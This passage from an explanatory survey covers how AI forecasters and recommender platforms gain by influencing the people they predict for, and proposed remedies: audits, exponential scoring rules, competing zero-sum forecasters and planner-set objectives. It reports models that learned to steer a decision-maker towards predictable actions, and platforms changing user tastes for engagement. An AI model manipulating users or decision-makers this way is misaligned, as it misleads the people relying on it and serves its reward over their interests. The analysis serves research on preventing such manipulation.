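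Chan proposes paying the forecaster a fixed amount instead of rewarding accuracy. The forecaster can lose money only by failing an audit, so its best strategy is to report the true probability. But the auditor needs an independent way to know that probability, and Chan says it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

The "true" probability here is also the one that held before the forecast. Suppose a candidate has a 90% chance of winning an election, and supporters stay home if victory looks certain. In one of Chan's models, publishing the 90% forecast lowers the chance to about 64%. The forecaster would pass the audit even though anyone who relied on the forecast would be badly misled.

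Oesterheld and colleagues still reward accuracy but change how forecasts are scored. For yes-or-no outcomes, they prove that if there is a known limit on how strongly people respond to a forecast, some scoring rule makes the highest-scoring forecast as close to honest as we like. The scores in their construction grow exponentially with the forecast.

The viewers show how this works. Let G(f) be the expected score of a forecast f that turns out to be exactly right, and let α again be how strongly viewers follow the forecast. Unless the best forecast is 0 or 100%, it exceeds the true chance by

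α × G′(f) / G″(f)

The numerator, G′, measures how much the forecaster gains from a more extreme outcome, and the denominator, G″, measures how severely the rule penalizes small errors. With squared error, the forecast overshoots by α times its distance from 50%, as found earlier. If G(f) is instead e^(kf), every forecast overshoots by α/k. When α is 0.2, setting k to 20 keeps the forecast within one percentage point of the truth.

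The drawback is extremely uneven stakes. With k at 20, a small error near 75% lowers the forecaster's score about 22,000 times as much as the same error near 25%. Training on such a score would teach a model little about the less keen viewers. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that achieves such accuracy, not just their own, has stakes that grow exponentially more uneven as the permitted error shrinks.

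These rules also favour some honest forecasts over others. In the bank example, a rule whose scores rise with the forecast chance of a run favours the 90% forecast, under which the bank probably fails. Reversing the rule makes it favour the 10% forecast. A designer who knows which outcome is better can choose the rule accordingly, but the forecaster is then helping to choose the outcome again.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to honesty in every case. When people respond only weakly to the forecast, the smallest error that a rule can guarantee is at least proportional to how strongly they respond. This result applies to a forecast of which of several clips a viewer will choose.

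### Competing forecasters

Hudson gets around some of these limits by using more than one forecaster. Each forecaster predicts what would happen under every available action, and a decision-maker then chooses an action. Each forecaster's score depends on its accuracy relative to the others. If the decision-maker's choice makes the outcome easier to predict, all the forecasters become more accurate, so none gains from having influenced the choice.

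In the earlier case, two actions had success chances of 50% and 25%, and a single forecaster gained by reporting 20% for the better one. Suppose there are instead two forecasters, and the user goes by the higher forecast for each action. Each forecaster's score is the other's squared error minus its own.

| Reports for the better action | Action chosen | Expected scores |
|---|---|---|
| Both say 50% | Better | 0 and 0 |
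| One says 20%, the other 50% | Better | −0.09 and +0.09 |
| Both say 20% | Worse | 0 and 0 |

If both forecasters lie, either can gain 0.09 by telling the truth, so the lie doesn't last. Exaggerating the worse action's chance fails too. If a forecaster put it at 90%, the user would believe that forecaster, who would then lose about 0.42 to an honest rival.

Hudson proves that this works for any number of actions and outcomes if the forecasters all know the true probabilities. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the action they most prefer, and the forecasts for that action are honest. He also proves that, among rules that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules like this one can guarantee this result. Ordinary training is therefore unlikely to produce such honest forecasts by accident.

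In a small artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson trained models in a way that deliberately rewarded them for influencing the decision. Models trained for accuracy alone learned to steer the decision-maker towards predictable actions. Their forecasts for the chosen action were very accurate, but their forecasts for all actions together got worse, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. The results kept improving under the zero-sum objective. This objective also reduced manipulation that a model had already learned, and in one version it did so faster than training without any reward for influence.

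Nobody has shown that this method works with real people, or proved that it works for forecasters with different information. It also requires a detailed list of actions. Hudson gives the example of a professor who asks which restaurant to visit but not what to order. A forecaster that predicts a disappointing meal could still lead the professor to order something cheap. Listing more detailed options reduces this problem, and a search that repeatedly halves the list can find the best option without comparing them all.

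Even if the forecasters were perfectly honest and had no incentive to change users, the platform would still have one. It could ask them how many clicks each feed would get after a year, learn that one feed would make users easier to satisfy, and choose it for that reason.

### Giving the objective to someone else

If a platform's own goal is the problem, a regulator could impose a different one. Rosenfeld and Xu would leave the weights in their measure of welfare to a *social planner*, a real or imagined body that represents society's preferences. Rosenfeld and Xu think that planners should still study how people respond to a policy, for example by considering whether students who are offered extra help will accept it.

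These weights determine how to compare different people, but a change of taste also requires comparing one person's earlier and later selves. Suppose a planner uses a weighted average for this too, as Pettigrew suggested. On the two-taste platform, changing users' taste scored 1.4 over ten steps when judged by their initial taste and 7.8 when judged by their taste at the time, while leaving it unchanged scored 6.0. The planner will leave users alone if their initial taste gets more than about 28% of the weight, or more than 37.5% if this has to hold for any horizon.

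This keeps foresight and removes the incentive in this example, but the right weight depends on what other tastes are available. If users could acquire a taste that earned 2 per step instead of 0.9, their initial taste would need about 74% of the weight over a long horizon. The planner also has to know what users wanted at the start, and whoever sets the weights gains considerable power over what other people come to like.

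The platform also loses money under the planner's objective. Its engagement is 23% lower in the ten-step example, so it probably wouldn't adopt that objective voluntarily. However, Chitiva and Hernández, who study which posts a platform shows to which users, give an example in which the platform is indifferent between three arrangements that differ in users' welfare and in polarization. A regulator could require the best of the three without reducing the platform's payoff.

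What a regulator can achieve also depends on how it defines welfare. In Chitiva and Hernández's model, a regulator who knows each user's type can either correct how much users do on the platform or narrow the gap between groups. Correcting users' activity has no benefit if the regulator judges welfare from the standpoint of people who don't yet know their type.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What it removes | What it leaves | What it costs |
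|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain until stable | Choosing a model for how it will change people | Shifts caused by retraining itself | The benefits of anticipating people's response |
| Shorten the horizon | Influence that is slow to carry out or pay off | Clickbait and other quick influence | Long-term planning, including teaching |
| Lengthen the horizon | Influence that lowers later reward | Slow influence that raises later reward | More ways for the system to influence people |
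| Ignore the route through preferences | Credit for reward gained by changing preferences | Unintended shifts | A simulation of users, and no credit for welcome changes |
| Fixed payment with audits | Any gain from misreporting | The effect of the forecast itself | An auditor who knows the true probability |
| Exponential scoring rule | Almost all dishonesty about yes-or-no outcomes | Dishonesty with three or more outcomes | Extremely uneven stakes |
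| Competing forecasters | Forecasters' gain from influencing a decision | The decision-maker's own incentives | Several well-informed forecasters and a detailed list of actions |
| Objective set by a planner | Gains from influence that the planner weighs heavily enough against | Disagreement about which preferences count | Often some engagement, and a planner with the power to enforce the objective |
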